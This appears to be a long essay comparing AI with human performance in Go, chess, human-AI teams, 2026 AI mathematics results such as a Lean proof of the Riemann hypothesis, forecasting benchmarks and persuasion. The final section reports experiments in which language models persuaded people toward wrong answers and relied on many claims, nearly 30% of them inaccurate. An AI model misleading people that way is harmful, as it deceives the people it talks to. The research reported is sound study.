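Ideas that people copy without understanding may not last. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, Brinkmann and colleagues (2022) had people solve planning puzzles in a chain, each seeing the previous player's solution, with an algorithm in one position. The people just after the algorithm did better, but the gain soon disappeared down the chain as players returned to their usual habits. Go players can consult an AI program every day, so they are less likely to lose what they learned from it. According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, many now train by reproducing AI's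 moves instead of developing their own style.

All this has improved human players, but they remain far weaker than the machines. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human Go player has passed 3,900 Elo, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 in 2017. Ratings from games between programs are only a rough guide, but this lead of almost 1,300 points is far larger than any plausible human gain since then.

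### Why chess players gained less

Bilalić and colleagues did a similar analysis of 11.6 million chess moves played from 1985 to 2021 by the top 20 players, the top 20 juniors and the top 20 seniors. Play improved gradually as engines became stronger, and the juniors jumped ahead around 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet had become common. But the researchers found no clear gain among the best players after neural-network engines arrived in the late 2010s.

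Magnus Carlsen called AlphaZero his hero and began to sacrifice pieces more often for long-term advantages. He went unbeaten in 125 games between 2018 and 2020, but his moves in 2018 and 2019 were no more accurate than in 2012 and 2013.

One likely reason is that chess players already had superhuman engines to learn from. Bilalić and colleagues estimate that the new engines were less than 30 Elo points stronger than the old ones. Go programs, by contrast, went from well below professionals to well above them within a few years. The researchers also left out the first ten moves of each game, where preparation with an engine helps most. A grandmaster may therefore have learned several of AlphaZero's ideas but found few chances to use them, or used them where this measure would miss the benefit.

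### When a person and an engine beat an engine

Players who can't match an engine can still use one during the game. In 1998 Kasparov drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match where both used computers. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, so the machines had removed most of his advantage.

In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with several ordinary computers, beating grandmasters who also had chess engines. They were skilled at deciding which positions to examine more deeply and which engine to trust when the engines disagreed. Kasparov wrote that even Hydra, the supercomputer that easily beat Michael Adams that year, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop.

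Such teams kept an edge for about another decade. Kevin Kelly reports in *The Inevitable* (2016) that in a 2014 freestyle event, teams won 53 games and engines playing alone won 42. The edge then faded as engines improved. It is unclear exactly when it ended, partly because few large freestyle tournaments took place afterwards.

Correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days for each move, is the closest thing to an ongoing test of pairing people with machines. At the top level, nearly every game is now a draw. Either people no longer add anything, or what they add can't change the result because the engine's moves are already good enough to draw. In Go, a human partner might still help occasionally by noticing the surrounded rings of stones that KataGo overlooks.

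### When combinations help

Outside games, the evidence on teams of people and AI is mixed. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results vary) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to do best.

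Two of the experiments show how much depends on who is stronger to begin with:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

AI helped people in both cases, but the team beat both of its members only in the first. This matches the overall pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found, with gains where people were better than the AI and losses where the AI was better. Teams also did better at creating content than at making decisions, though only about a tenth of the results involved creating content.

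Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions, and a human reviewer overrules 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones.

- If the AI is right on 60 of 100 questions, the person corrects 24 errors and spoils 6 right answers, so the team gets 78.
- If the AI is right on 90, the person corrects 6 errors and spoils 9 right answers, so the team gets 87.

With the same reviewing skill, the person helps the weaker AI but holds back the stronger one. To stay useful as the AI improves, people have to get better at recognizing its mistakes or leave more of its answers unchanged.

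Vaccaro and colleagues covered studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most research on current language models. Two later trials tested such models on medical questions. In a 2025 trial by Selin Everett and colleagues, 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases. Those with ordinary reference tools scored 75%. Those who worked with an AI system scored 82% when they gave their opinion first and 85% when the AI did. The AI alone scored 90%, though the difference between it and the teams was not statistically significant. The clinicians did better with the AI, but there was no sign that they added to what it could do alone.

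Members of the public did worse in a trial that Andrew Bean and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. The researchers asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what might be wrong in described medical cases. The language models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full description. People who consulted the same models named one less than 35% of the time, no better than a control group using whatever they normally would. The people using the models often left out important details when describing the case, and they didn't always recognize the model's correct suggestions.

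## AI mathematics in 2026: what was found and what people understand

In mathematics, AI can be compared with science as a whole, the hardest baseline there is. A famous open problem has defeated everyone who tried it, whatever tools and colleagues they had. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recounts how AI began to solve such problems within a single half-year:

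- In May an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart.
- In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize.
- On October 6 it released hundreds of manuscripts on open problems in one day.
- On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude.

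Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) explains that computer scientists had long treated this problem as a warm-up for P versus NP, the most famous question in their field.

### How much AI has solved

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved within six months, during a wave of solutions by AI and by people relying heavily on it. That is more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and at least 68 times the average pace of those years. The previous record for a whole year was four.

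AI could have raised the pace of solutions just by working faster than people. At the old rate, people would have solved another 32 of these problems by about 2060, so science as a whole might have needed only more time. But nobody knows whether they would have solved the same 32, and some problems stay open for much longer, such as the Riemann hypothesis, which had already been open for 167 years.

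Ranking problems by mentions addresses the suspicion that AI solves questions nobody had seriously tried. djbinder also found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against another suspicion, that AI is mainly good at counterexamples. A machine can search for a counterexample by testing candidates without any theory of why one should work, and finding 9 is enough to disprove the claim that every odd number above 1 is prime. In August, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) still sorted AI's advances into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques.

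The October release fits this pattern. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems and released results on 372 of them, including 78 counterexamples. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. An average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics.

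The model therefore produced no result worth reporting on about nine in ten problems, but some of its successes astonished specialists. Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought one of the results, a weaker statement related to the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction".

### 3SUM: a new idea that saves almost nothing

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Programmers have long had a good method:

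1. Sort the list. Suppose this gives −7, −3, 1, 2, 5, 9.
2. Take the first number, −7, and look for two others that add up to 7. Start with the smallest and largest of the rest, −3 and 9, which make 6.
3. When the sum is too small, replace the smaller number with the next one up. When it is too large, replace the larger number with the next one down. Here that gives 1 + 9 = 10, then 1 + 5 = 6, then 2 + 5 = 7.
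4. If no pair works, move on to the second number in the list, and so on.

For n numbers this takes about n² steps. Computer scientists widely believed that no method could get the exponent below 2, and they used this belief to argue that many other problems were hard. In October 2026 an internal Anthropic model proved that a lower exponent is possible. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, two experts on such problems, simplified and strengthened the proof and published a method with an exponent of 1.9992.

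The new method overturned a long-held belief but has no practical use. On a billion numbers, it reduces 10¹⁸ steps to about 9.84 × 10¹⁷, a saving of 1.6%, ignoring any extra work it needs at each step. It would halve the number of steps only on a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. Merge sort, by comparison, made finding duplicates among a billion names 33 million times faster.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects no direct practical use from OpenAI's October results either. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, by replacing a factor of log n with (log n)^0.9999999999999. He thinks the benefit would come later, once mathematicians understood the ideas in the papers and applied them elsewhere.

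The 3SUM proof has already reached that stage. Alman and Vassilevska Williams could not have strengthened an argument they didn't follow.

### Minimum spanning trees: ideas from AI, checking by people

Suppose a company wants to link a set of towns by cable at the lowest cost. It can sort the possible links from cheapest to most expensive, then lay each one in turn unless the towns at its ends are already connected. The resulting network is a *minimum spanning tree*. Sorting m links takes about m log m steps, and for decades computer scientists had looked for a method that needs no random choices and takes time proportional to m. Every method has to read all the links, so none could be faster than that by more than a constant factor.

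On November 23, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted such a method. They used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" with "minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the argument.

This gain is also tiny in practice. The best earlier method of this kind took m steps times a factor that stays at about 4 or less for any network that could exist. In 2002, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method that they proved was as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, but they could not work out how fast that was. The new result implies that their method takes time proportional to m, so people had an equally good method for 24 years without knowing its speed.

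### The Unique Games Conjecture: a new construction

Suppose a school wants to split its pupils into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite teams. Finding the best split takes far too long in a big school, but since the 1990s a fast method has guaranteed a split at least 87.8% as good as the best one. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implies that guaranteeing 88% is *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast way to do it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems. Nearly all experts believe such methods are impossible. The conjecture implies similar limits for many other tasks.

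An OpenAI model proved the conjecture in October, with a version of the proof in Lean. Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. Her judgment is the strongest evidence from these cases that AI can invent mathematical ideas as well as apply human ones. It is also evidence that people can understand such ideas, since she recognized this one as new within days.

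The theorem also applies to AI, so if the experts are right that no fast method solves NP-hard problems, no AI will ever find a fast method that guarantees the school 88%.

### Fluids: a paper and a proof that don't match

The Euler equations describe a fluid without friction, and the Navier–Stokes equations add friction. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can *blow up*, meaning that some quantity, such as its speed, becomes infinite in finite time.

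In September Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University proved that a fluid obeying the Euler equations can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on it. Tao (2026) explained that their proof builds on an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who repeatedly add small, rapid ripples to an existing flow. The slower part of the flow amplifies each ripple until the ripple dominates, at which point the next one is added. AI contributed significantly to the arguments, which Alpöge and Buckmaster spent weeks reworking into an acceptable form.

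Proofs of blowup without any outside force appeared on November 20. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked that day's results by how well people had "digested" them. The Euler proof, which Alpöge and Buckmaster wrote with Matei Coiculescu and a lot of help from AI, ranked first because people can read it. The Navier–Stokes proof ranked second and the Riemann hypothesis last. The Navier–Stokes paper still needs professional rewriting, but its strategy is clear and is one experts expected. A computer finds an approximate flow that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, and the proof then shows that an exact solution lies close to it.

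Alexander Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof doesn't correspond to the written version, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). A successful check in Lean establishes the theorem, but someone who studies the written version may be learning a different argument, which no computer has checked.

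### What the Riemann hypothesis is about

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for any s above 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ...

A standard method extends this function to nearly all complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The extended function's value at s = −1 is Ramanujan's −1/12. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that a is exactly 1/2 at all these other points. The first of them is roughly 1/2 + 14.13i.

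These zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A classical formula estimates how many primes there are below any number. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula's estimate is too high by 38,263. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error at a trillion is less than 1.1 million, and it implies a similar limit for all larger numbers, including those far too large for any computer to check.

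Hardly anyone doubted that the Riemann hypothesis was true. Mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results of the form "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ..." (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*), and the proof removed the condition from all of them.

Few people expected a proof so soon. Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might arrive in 2050, and that expert forecasters gave a 10% chance that another million-dollar problem would be solved in 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks this result differs from earlier ones because people had named it in advance as a warning sign. People could reasonably ask whether the earlier results showed AI solving only those famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that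 question is much harder to raise about a problem chosen beforehand for its difficulty.

### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude for months. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. He announced that the written version was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted three days later that this figure was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as about 60,000 pages.

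Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any proof that an AI writes in Lean. Torres describes how mathematicians answered them for this one:

1. *Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean?* Lean's library, mathlib, already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which people had written for the project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Nobody had to rely on wording that came with the proof.
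2. *Does the code compile?* Andrew Sutherland at MIT compiled it, and so did Simon DeDeo at Carnegie Mellon.
3. *Does it prove the theorem as stated?* If the code had quietly replaced the zeta function with one that has no zeros, the hypothesis would be trivially true. Two comparison programs confirmed that the theorem matched mathlib's.
4. *Does it exploit a bug in Lean?* Several checkers that other people had written independently also accepted the proof.

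On November 21, one day after the release, the organizations behind Lean and mathlib announced that they had "full confidence" in it.

Mathematicians could be certain of the theorem because the check didn't require them to follow the argument, just as Ana's interactive proof about the two balls didn't. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

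People could use calculus long before they could fully justify it, whereas the Riemann proof was fully justified when it appeared, but nobody could use its method.

Unlike Alpöge's proof, which was correct but which nobody could read, a human attempt from the same day was readable but failed. Alessandro Masullo had written the 940-page draft without AI, and Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it a year earlier than planned. Within about eight hours, several readers using AI models had reported problems. A public project of about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. McBurnett writes that they found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument depended on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

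### Ten days of digestion

By the end of November, people working with AI had produced much shorter versions. McBurnett lists most of them:

| Version | Length | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Original write-up | About 60,000 pages | Alpöge and Claude |
| Original Lean proof | 17 million lines | Alpöge and Claude |
| Shortened Lean proof | 300,000 lines | Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, with Claude |
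| Exposition | 265 pages | Michael Rubinstein, directing three AI systems |
| Account that takes some steps on trust | 73 pages | Jimmie Adriazola, directing Claude |
| Outline of the shortened proof | 45 pages | Rubinstein |

At ten seconds a line, reading the original Lean code would take 24 years of full-time work. The shortened version would take five months.

Experts can also say roughly what mathematics the proof uses. On a first look, Tao thought it used the full power of modern work on the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. The Langlands program, begun in 1967, is a set of theorems and conjectures that connect whole-number equations with highly symmetric functions. Arithmetic geometry treats the solutions of such equations as points on curves and surfaces. André Weil and Pierre Deligne had used this kind of geometry to prove counterparts of the Riemann hypothesis for finite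 number systems, so people already had reason to try this approach. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

On December 1, Jack Thorne, a number theorist at Cambridge, gave a talk on the proof to a packed main lecture theater, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. By then mathematicians were explaining parts of the proof to one another, though an outline is much easier to follow than the steps that make it work. Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

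Axiom has already extended the method to families of similar functions, assuming three published theorems. Applying a method to new cases is normally good evidence that someone understands it, but Axiom develops AI for mathematics, so the extension may be better evidence of what its software can do than of what its staff understand.

### Why the proof is so hard to read

So far, everything that experts have identified in Claude's proof is familiar. If Claude had reasoned in concepts that people lack, short summaries in ordinary mathematical language should have been impossible, or should have left out whatever made the proof work. The existing summaries are too recent to rule out such an omission, particularly the one that takes steps on trust. Yates compares the result to AlphaGo's move 37, which professional Go players came to understand.

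Bad writing explains much more. Within days, Sernau and colleagues cut the Lean proof to about 1/58 of its length. Alpöge had guessed this was possible, writing "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". Aryal found the same weakness, on a smaller scale, in OpenAI's proofs.

Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests measuring how comprehensible a proof is by its size relative to a shared library of concepts. A proof can refer to a concept in the library by name, but has to build any other concept from scratch. A long proof may therefore have a much shorter equivalent that uses better definitions. Comprehensibility doesn't depend only on size, since the fraction 1103/99² in Ramanujan's formula is very short and still baffling. But the measure gives people something to aim for, and the theorems on proof speed-up show how much the right concept can shorten a proof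 in some cases. They don't guarantee that such a concept exists for a given proof.

If the written version shrank as much as the Lean code, it would be about 1,000 pages long. People have managed much longer proofs. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, takes up more than 10,000 pages by about a hundred mathematicians.

What remains may still be hard for people because it is so broad. Suppose a proof needs ten specialized theories out of a hundred. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose the ten, and a mathematician who knows three of the hundred well is unlikely to think of the right combination. Five specialists who knew all ten between them might never meet. A model trained on the whole literature can try combinations that no single person would consider.

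The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favorite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from another field, the study of long-run averages. He told Proofs and Prompts that he found the trick, and two papers that used it, in OpenAI's "deeply creative" October solutions to two problems that had almost nothing in common. He knew the trick better than anyone but had not applied it to either problem.

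The evidence therefore fits an unusually broad combination of known ideas, badly written up, much better than reasoning that people can't follow. AI also produces new ideas, as Moshkovitz's verdict on the Unique Games proof shows, and the Riemann proof may contain some. In March Tao said that mathematicians prized the problem partly because they expected it to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Williams thinks the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains either. Alpöge thinks that mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and that any real difficulty shows "our setup is just dumb at the moment".

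### Whether a proof has to explain anything

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the Riemann proof is not a proof in the full sense, because a proof must be something people can share and understand, and it must give them insight. Mathematicians value proofs because anyone can, in principle, check the reasoning themselves instead of trusting someone else. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean, so they have to trust a computer to check it.

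Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton go further in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), calling OpenAI's October release "industrial pollution". In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which mathematicians read, criticize, generalize and use it. DeMillo and Lipton say the release uses up the attention this process depends on.

If a specialist needs two weeks to work through a manuscript, the 722 in the release would take one person about 29 years. Tens of thousands of research mathematicians could share that work, although many of the topics have only a handful of specialists. Keeping up would be much harder if a release of that size came out every month.

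Mathematicians already accept theorems that nobody has checked by hand, which is an argument against calling such results unproved. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough for any map, using a computer to work through nearly 2,000 cases. Human checking is also less reliable than De Toffoli and Duede's ideal suggests, and they acknowledge that published proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. A Lean certificate is better evidence that a theorem is true than a referee's report is.

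Much of this dispute is about the word "proof". Both sides accept that the theorem is true and that people don't yet understand why, but they disagree about whether showing that a theorem is true is enough to make something a proof. The practical question is what mathematicians lose when they get answers without explanations. Tao (2026) used the Navier–Stokes problem as an example five days before OpenAI's announcement about it. Engineers already know how well their fluid simulations work, so the answer would change little for them. The problem was valuable because people would have had to develop new methods to solve it. An AI solution that doesn't teach people those methods could make the problem less useful as a source of further progress.

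In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) describes proofs as a proxy for the real goal, human understanding. The proxy worked as long as people had to understand a problem to solve it. He proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", which would help readers see how someone might have thought of an idea.

Tao made a similar case in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. He argued that mathematicians should put less weight on being first to prove a theorem and more on digesting it through exposition, refereeing, publication and "canonicalization". Canonicalization means giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". He called AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed" because AI tends to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones.

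The shortened Riemann proof suggests that AI is improving at the work Tao wants more of. That would reduce the risk that correct results accumulate while nobody knows why they are true. But people would then depend on AI for the explanations as well as the proofs.

### How much people contributed

Human help ranged from almost none to months of collaboration. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to Quanta. For 3SUM and minimum spanning trees, people contributed mainly after the AI had found the central ideas. For the September result on the fluid equations, people supplied the original approach and rewrote the arguments.

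The proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed the most human guidance. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have proved it alone, because Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician who also knows AI well, guided the work throughout. An earlier attempt by Claude, which Anthropic published in August, had failed. But Alpöge says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

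Marcus may be right about the systems of November 2026, but that doesn't mean a human achieved the result alone. Generations of exceptionally talented mathematicians had worked on the hypothesis without Claude and failed. As far as anyone can tell, the proof required both human and AI. It is therefore evidence about what a person with AI can do that science as a whole could not do without AI, and weaker evidence about what AI can do alone. The October results and the minimum spanning tree method are better evidence about what AI can do alone, although they solved less famous problems.

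In every one of these cases people had also chosen the problem, often decades earlier, and written the literature from which the AI learned.

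## Head-to-head tests in forecasting, persuasion and research judgement

AI could become much better than people at reasoning about elections and still predict them hardly any better. Even with unlimited skill and time, nobody could settle next year's election the way a mathematician could settle any question that has a proof, because the result depends partly on things that haven't happened yet. On tasks like this, that uncertainty may limit how well any mind can do.

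### Comparing AI with people and their tools

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect such limits to be common. They see AI as a technology like electricity or the internet rather than as a new species. People today can do far more than their distant ancestors with much the same brains, because they have inherited better tools and more knowledge. In their account, AI is one more tool, so the fair comparison is between AI and people who also have tools.

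Narayanan and Kapoor accept that chess engines play far better than people, but they think few important tasks resemble chess. They argue that on many other tasks, most of the remaining error comes from chance and trained people are already near the limit. They therefore predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

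The word "simple" excludes the AI being tested, since letting people use it would remove any gap. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be false.

### What a perfect forecaster could score

The usual measure of a forecast is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better.

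| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

Suppose the available evidence justifies a probability of p, and a forecaster gives q. Over many such questions, the average score will be p(1 − p) + (q − p)². If p is 80% and q is 70%, that is 0.16 + 0.01. Better judgment could remove the 0.01, but the 0.16 would remain for anyone with the same evidence.

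More evidence can reduce the 0.16. A forecaster who hears that the favorite is about to withdraw can lower the forecast from 80% to almost 0%. An AI that reads every local newspaper in a country may have evidence that no team of people has time to collect. So nobody can tell from a forecaster's past scores how much of the error was chance.

### AI against the best human forecasters

*Superforecasters* are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench compares them with AI on two kinds of question. Some come from data series, such as share prices or counts of armed clashes. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events.

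In April 2026, superforecasters led on the market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 (higher is better), according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own company, so it has an interest in the result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July a system from Cassi AI had become the first AI to pass the superforecasters' median on market questions. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the benchmark overall.

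This comparison has a serious weakness. The superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. It planned a new round for the fall of 2026.

Another weakness is that forecasters on the market questions receive the current market price, which is already a crowd's forecast, and could score well by repeating it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked who had done better than that. By August ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 had scored worse than the price. At the usual 5% threshold, about 26 of the 527 would seem to beat the price through luck alone. After allowing for this, Dominus found that none had beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. On these questions, neither the best people nor the best AI have shown that they can add much to the market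 price.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, ran a cleaner test by giving both sides the same questions at the same time. From January to April 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the best AI bots answered 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

The bots' average score against the professionals was −1.25, where zero means equal accuracy. On a yes-or-no question, a bot team would get that score if it gave a 59.3% chance to something that happened and the professionals gave it 60%. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots had scored −20.03, which corresponds to 49% against 60%. Given the margin of error, the newer score could be anywhere from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could be more accurate. The professionals won 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

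In the individual rankings, nine of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot. The bots did better in teams. The best bot scored −4.51 on its own against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding many weaker bots made the forecasts worse again. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* had complained that it is unfair to compare one model with the median of a crowd, and these figures support that complaint.

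The evidence that AI has already passed the best forecasters is weaker. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of several analyses, describes a system with a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters. That is roughly the difference between giving 67.1% and 66.7% to an event that happens. The system also answered the questions after they had resolved, so its searches could have returned the answers, although its developers found such leaks in only 1.65% of search results. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander (July 2026) estimated that the best systems would score about 31 where top professionals score 36, and expected them to catch up in about six months.

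Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has held so far, because AI has caught up with trained forecasters but not clearly passed them. However, AI closed most of the gap in about a year. Equal scores could mean that both have reached the limit of what anyone can predict, or that AI is still improving and will pass the humans. Metaculus's own strongest bot in the spring used GPT-5.1, which newer models have overtaken, so the next rounds should help show which explanation is right.

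### How far ahead the weather is predictable

Weather forecasting has a better-understood limit than politics, and even there the ceiling is in dispute. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that no forecast of the details of the weather can be much good beyond about two weeks, however well people measure today's conditions. Small errors grow into larger ones, and the smallest grow fastest. The argument works like this, in round numbers:

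1. Suppose an error 1,000 kilometers across takes five days to spread to 2,000 kilometers, by which time the forecast is useless.
2. At each smaller scale, doubling takes 0.63 times as long. An error 500 kilometers across takes about three days to reach 1,000, one of 250 kilometers takes two days to reach 500, and so on.
3. The times add up to 5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + ..., which never exceeds 13.5 days, even for errors that start out infinitely small.

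In this example, someone who measured everything down to one kilometer would already have all but two hours of the possible 13.5 days, so a superintelligence with perfect instruments could add only two hours.

In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim of the University of Washington tested the limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast, using GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on decades of past weather. They made two forecasts for each day of 2020, compared them with the actual weather, and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. The adjusted forecasts had 86% less error at ten days, and for more than 30 days they were more accurate than a guess based on the usual weather for the season.

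Vonich and Hakim needed to know the later weather to find the right starting conditions, so these were not real forecasts. Some of their adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's faults. When they gave the same starting conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, and the benefit peaked at four days. GraphCast may also be the wrong kind of model for the question. Lorenz's argument depends on tiny errors growing rapidly, and in 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that such errors grow more slowly in Pangu-Weather than in conventional physics-based models.

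So Lorenz may still be right about the atmosphere. But the experiment suggests that part of the error in today's forecasts comes from poor knowledge of the starting conditions, which people or AI could improve.

Nobody has a calculation like Lorenz's for elections and wars. The main evidence that trained forecasters are near the ceiling is that people have not found a way to do much better. The quality of professional Go play also hardly changed for 66 years before AlphaGo showed how much room for improvement was left.

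### Persuasion

Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues tested persuasion in 2025 with 1,242 Americans. Some took an online quiz and earned a bonus for correct answers. For each question, they chatted with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer or a wrong one. Human persuaders earned a bonus for succeeding. The table shows how often quiz takers chose the answer the persuader argued for.

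| Persuader argued for | Human persuader | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| A wrong answer | 35.4% | 45.7% |
| Either | 59.9% | 67.5% |

The AI closed 23% of the gap between people's results and the best possible result for right answers, and 16% for wrong ones. Its absolute lead was three times as large for wrong answers because people had left much more room for improvement there.

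Choosing a wrong answer cost the quiz takers money, so this is close to the task Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. The result doesn't refute them, because the sums were small and the human persuaders were ordinary participants with no training. The AI's advantage also shrank as the quiz went on, perhaps because people grew used to its style.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest persuasion experiments, with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model. The most persuasive setup moved people by about 16 points on average compared with a control group, and by 26 points if they had disagreed at first. Models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and nearly 30% of the claims in the most persuasive setup were inaccurate.

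Larger models were more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in computing power added only about 1.6 points. Training models specifically to persuade helped more. In a separate 2025 study of single written messages, with 24 models and 25,982 Americans, Hackenburg and colleagues again found that size brought sharply diminishing returns. The audience could also limit progress, since some people will not change their minds whatever anyone tells them.

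Unlike the studies above, another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with professionals. In it, 4,955 Americans read political messages by GPT-4 or by human experts in persuasion. GPT-4 roughly matched the experts and beat them on some issues. In December 2025 Hause Lin and colleagues reported that a conversation with an AI supporting Kamala Harris had moved Trump supporters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the estimated effect of political advertisements in recent American elections. But a viewer can't argue with an advertisement, so part of the difference may come from having a conversation. A fair test would compare the AI with trained canvassers who had the same ten minutes with the same voters.

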